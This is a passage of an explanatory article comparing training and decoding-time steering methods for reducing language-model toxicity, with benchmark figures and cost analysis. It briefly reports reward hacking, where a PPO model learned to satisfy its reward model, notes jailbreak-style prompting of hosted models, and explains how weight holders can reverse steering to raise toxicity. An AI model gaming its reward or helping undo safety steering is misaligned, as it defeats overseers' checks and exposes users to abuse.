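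Human raters saw smaller differences. They judged Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14 percent of pairs and more toxic in 10 percent. When Quark was compared with DAPT on the RealToxicityPrompts openings, each was judged less toxic in 12 percent of pairs, although their automatic scores were 3.5 and 36.0 percent. The raters compared single continuations. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, those scores would correspond to about 0.1 and 1.8 percent per text, so few pairs would contain any toxic text.

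Quark also lost less fluency than PPO or DExperts. It raised perplexity by 10 percent over its own baseline, while PPO and DExperts each raised it by just over a quarter. The raw perplexities, 12.5 for Quark and 32.4 for DExperts, can't be compared directly because their baselines differ, as in the earlier comparison with RAD.

### Did RAD catch up with training?

Deng and Raffel concluded that RAD, which adds a small reward model's scores to the logits, matches the best training methods. In their table, 1.4 percent of openings led to toxic text under RAD with moderate steering (β = 50). Among the training methods, the figure was 3.5 percent for Quark, 4.4 percent for PPO and 9.3 percent for DAPT.

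However, the figures for Quark and PPO are from 2022, while the others are from 2023, after Perspective had become more lenient. Deng and Raffel didn't rescore Quark and PPO because both had trained on Perspective's scores, and training with the newer version would have produced different models. Rescoring lowered the figure for the same DAPT output from 36.0 to 9.3 percent, and for the same DExperts output from 12.8 to 2.1 percent.

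If Quark's score had fallen similarly, by a factor of four to six, it would have been between 0.6 and 0.9 percent. RAD scored 1.4 percent at β = 50 and 0.5 percent at β = 100, so it is plausible that RAD roughly matches training, but the table doesn't show that RAD is better.

### Rewriting the training data

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the largest recent comparison in *Detoxification for LLM*. They prompt a language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to rewrite each passage in a collection of hate speech to remove the hate but keep the meaning.

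Instructions alone leave too much toxicity, so the method also steers the rewriting token by token. It compares the larger model's next-token distribution with that of a smaller Qwen2.5 trained on the hate speech. The more the two distributions differ, the more tokens it penalises and the heavier the penalty, but it penalises only tokens that the smaller model favours. The larger model writes several versions at different temperatures, and a program keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

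Shao and colleagues then trained four models, released between 2019 and 2023, on the rewritten text. They tested the models on ToxiGen, a set of openly and subtly hateful statements about minority groups. The table shows the share of statements that led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts, for the kinds of hate that the training text covered. Perplexity is in brackets.

| Model | No intervention | DExperts | Trained on rewritten text |
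|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% (17.5) | 48% (18.1) | 18% (21.5) |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% (7.5) | 45% (10.6) | 16% (18.4) |
| OPT 6.7B | 79% (16.7) | 60% (26.7) | 16% (22.9) |
| Falcon 7B | 59% (10.7) | 29% (28.2) | 13% (25.0) |

Training clearly reduced toxicity more than steering did, and it worked almost as well on hate against disabled people, which the training text had left out. However, the comparison is biased towards training, because the classifier Detoxify was used both to help choose the rewritten passages for training and to score the results. The trained models may have learned to write text that Detoxify scores as non-toxic.

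The trained models also became more repetitive. For GPT-2 XL, the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22, while it was 0.44 with DExperts. Falcon's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 39.3 to 35.1 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so Falcon lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on four models that had already trained on ordinary web text, and showed that rewritten text works well for further training. They present the method as a way to remove toxicity before a model learns it, but it is not yet known whether a model trained only on cleaned text would behave better.

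Token-level steering made the rewritten training text more effective at reducing toxicity. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on passages rewritten with instructions alone, 48 percent of the test statements still led to toxic text. When they also used steering to rewrite the passages, this fell to 26 percent. A developer who prepares data this way needs to run steering only while writing the training text, not every time the finished model is used.

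### Tests of general preference

The available comparison with DPO measures general helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, not toxicity. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. They then trained one copy further with DPO and steered another with their own method, value-augmented sampling. GPT-4 rated the steered answers better 55 percent of the time. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, the steered model scored 4.29 out of ten and the DPO model scored 3.91.

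This small advantage took a lot of computation, because the value network was as large as the base model and had to score many candidates for every token. With the same computation, a user could draw ten or more answers from the DPO model and keep the best, which might work just as well.

PPO did poorly in the conversation test, where Han and colleagues tried three software libraries and more than 20 combinations of settings without getting stable training. PPO worked well for Lu and colleagues on toxicity, so this failure reflects PPO's sensitivity to its setup more than the limits of what it can achieve. In a separate test on short summaries, PPO got higher rewards than value-augmented sampling, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from value-augmented sampling 56 percent of the time. The PPO-trained model had partly learned to satisfy the reward model instead of writing better summaries.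 A model trained on a toxicity score could likewise learn to write toxic text that the classifier misses, and very strong steering could have the same effect.

### Choosing between them

| | Training | Steering with a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Whoever holds the weights | Whoever can see the likely next tokens and choose among them |
| Cost before use | Training the large model | Training the small model |
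| Extra cost per token | None | Small for a large base model, high for a small one |
| Changing the strength | New training, unless the developer trained in several levels | Changing one number |
| Combining goals | Usually one combined reward, fixed in advance | A weighted sum of separate scores |
| Use with another model | None | Possible if the vocabularies match |
| New base model | Train again | Test again, and often train a new small model |

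Whether steering or training takes less arithmetic depends on how much text the model will generate. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one. By Deng and Raffel's estimates, RAD adds about 3 percent to the arithmetic of generating text with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Training that model on 100 million tokens would therefore take as much arithmetic as steering adds over roughly 11 billion generated tokens. A company whose model generates 2 million tokens a day would reach that total in about 15 years, and one whose model generates a billion a day would reach it in 11 days. For GPT-2 Large, where RAD more than triples the arithmetic, steering would overtake training far sooner.

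Steering at decoding time has less of an advantage in run-time control than it used to. With value-augmented sampling, Han and colleagues could make answers gradually shorter by raising a single number. But developers now train models to apply different standards to different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that refuses more when the system has flagged a user as high-risk and applies stricter limits to users under 18. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt further improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A customer can use such instructions without access to probabilities, though the instructions offer less precise control than a numerical setting.

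Steering has a clearer advantage when users want to combine goals. Han and colleagues trained separate value networks for three qualities of a summary and added their estimates together during decoding, which improved all three qualities. When they trained a model with PPO on the sum of the three rewards, the model shifted between the rewards and neglected some. With steering, a user can also change how much each goal counts later without training anything.

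Einbinder and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat fine-tuning whenever the base model or the goal changes. But the auxiliary model used for steering may also need retraining if a new base model writes differently or has a different vocabulary. Repeating the fine-tuning adds little work for a large developer, since every new model goes through alignment training anyway.

### Softer wording or a different answer

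The strongest reason to train the model is that many harmful answers contain no harmful words. Suppose a student asks for a message telling a classmate that nobody would miss them. Steering with a toxicity model can remove the insults but may leave a polite message that is just as cruel. Training can teach the model to detect the purpose of the request, decline to write the message and reply with a question about what happened.

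OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The model has to infer the intent from the whole conversation and respond in a way that calms the situation. Astra did better on these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. An auxiliary model based on GPT-2 could hardly infer intent from a whole conversation, because it can read only about a thousand tokens at a time, and rectification's network trained on texts of about 30 tokens.

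Part of this limitation comes from using small auxiliary models rather than from steering itself. A larger value network trained on whole conversations could judge intent too, though it would add more delay. Steering can also produce refusals. Proxy-tuning raised the probability of phrases like "I cannot" because its small chat model had learned to refuse. A value filter, however, can lead to a refusal only if the base model already gives one some probability.

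Refusing also makes little sense in some applications. An autocomplete tool or a program that continues stories has no request to decline, and its users mainly want the next words to be free of abuse. Most detoxification research tests this kind of text continuation.

### What someone with the weights can undo

Neither approach protects a model from someone who has its weights. Steering is easier to remove, because that person can run the base model with an ordinary sampling program, whereas removing trained behaviour takes some further training. Einbinder and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. A steering program outside the model would still work afterwards, although its estimates might need updating.

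The same person can also reverse the steering to make the output more toxic. DExperts with a negative α raises the probability of words that are more likely under the toxic model, and Liu and colleagues trained a usable toxic model on about 650 comments in three minutes. Cleaning the base model's training data would probably not prevent this, because the toxic model supplies the missing vocabulary and style.

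The provider of a hosted model controls both the weights and the sampling program, so users can't undo the training or switch off the steering. They can still try to write prompts that get a trained model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

### How much toxicity is left in current models?

Published tests of the leading hosted models don't give a simple error rate. OpenAI says its standard tests of disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", meaning recent models passed nearly all of them. It now uses difficult conversations based on real use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that error rates on these don't represent those in average traffic. On requests that combine text and images, Astra scored slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the hate category, but the difference was not statistically significant.

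Anthropic says Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and refuses very few harmless ones. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety tests mixed compared with Mythos 5. Abusive language is only a small part of the harms these tests cover. The results suggest that spontaneous abuse in ordinary conversation is now rare, but they don't measure how rare.

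Smaller open models have more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B seldom continued non-toxic openings with toxic text, but often did so when the opening was toxic. Einbinder and colleagues tested recent small models on prompts from safety datasets and found that 76 to 86 percent of responses were safe without steering, depending on the dataset. Unsafe responses included dangerous advice as well as abuse.

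Token-level steering is therefore most useful where alignment training is missing or weak. The clearest case is base models without instruction tuning, which still continue text much as it would appear on the web. People who run open-weight models can also steer them without the cost of further training or the risk of damaging other abilities. A school or forum that wants to avoid mild swearing that a general-purpose model allows could train a small model on its own examples and adjust the steering strength as complaints come in.

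Steering can also serve as a second layer over a trained model. OpenAI's account of the work leading up to Astra describes a similar arrangement of trained refusals, separate safety classifiers and later detection of misuse. In a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra on its own refused 91.5 percent of requests, leaving the rest for the other layers to catch. However, those other layers mostly block or flag content rather than adjust token probabilities as steering does.

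Some evidence suggests that steering adds to the benefit of training. On the hardest openings, DAPT reduced GPT-2 XL's toxic share from 61.1 to 51.5 percent, and adding mild self-debiasing reduced it to 40.8 percent with almost no change in perplexity. Einbinder and colleagues' value filter raised the share of safe responses from 76 to 93.5 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset where the unfiltered model did worst, but that setting allowed the filter to disturb up to 85 percent of the responses that were already safe.

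Needless changes to acceptable answers matter more as the trained model improves. Suppose a filter prevents 80 percent of toxic answers and needlessly changes 1 percent of acceptable ones. If 3 percent of a base model's answers are toxic, the filter changes about 0.4 acceptable answers for every toxic one it prevents. If only one in 10,000 of a trained model's answers is toxic, that ratio rises to about 125. With exact value estimates, Einbinder and colleagues' bound would keep needless changes below 0.005 percent of the trained model's acceptable answers at a cut-off of 0.3. Adding steering to a well-trained model therefore requires a much more accurate auxiliary model than adding it to GPT-2.
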